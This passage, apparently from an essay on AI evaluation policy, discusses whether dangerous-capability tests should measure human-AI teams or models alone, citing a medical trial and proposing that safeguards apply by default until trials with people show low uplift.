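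The reason to test the operator and the AI together is that they would cause harm together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of dangerous capabilities as essentially evaluations of a human-AI team, and argues that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks. It cites research in which improving an AI's accuracy on its own reduced the team's performance, because people found the AI harder to predict. The claim about underestimating is too general, since the models' own scores in the British medical trial greatly overestimated what people could do with them, but an error in either direction is a reason to include people in the test.

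They mainly aim to steer AI research towards tools that help people instead of replacing them. That argument doesn't apply to dangerous capabilities, because nobody wants developers competing to build the most effective human-AI team there.

Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping quick tests of the model alone as the first of three tiers, followed by simulated users for rapid development and trials with real participants for systems close to deployment. Simulation is the weakest tier for judging thresholds. Simulated patients did much better than real ones in the medical trial, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that simulations are no substitute for people.

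Much of this dispute depends on how well a model's score when tested on its own predicts what people achieve with it. If the prediction were reliable, a developer could run one large trial with users, find the model-alone score that corresponds to dangerous uplift, and use the faster model-alone test from then on. This approach would have failed in the medical trial, where exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. It is more promising for cyber attacks, where the model can carry out most of the steps itself, than for laboratory work.

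A developer could also use the two kinds of test for different purposes, applying stronger safeguards as soon as a model passes a fast test and removing them only if a trial with people puts the upper bound on uplift below the level that matters. A slow trial would then delay the removal of safeguards instead of their introduction, and the developer, which has the money, would have a reason to pay for a large one. The score that triggers safeguards would have to be low, because a model that fails alone may succeed with a little help from an expert. As models improve, nearly every new one would pass such a test, as Anthropic's models already do on its best task-based tests for AI research. Safeguards would then be the default, and only the trials could show which models don't need them.
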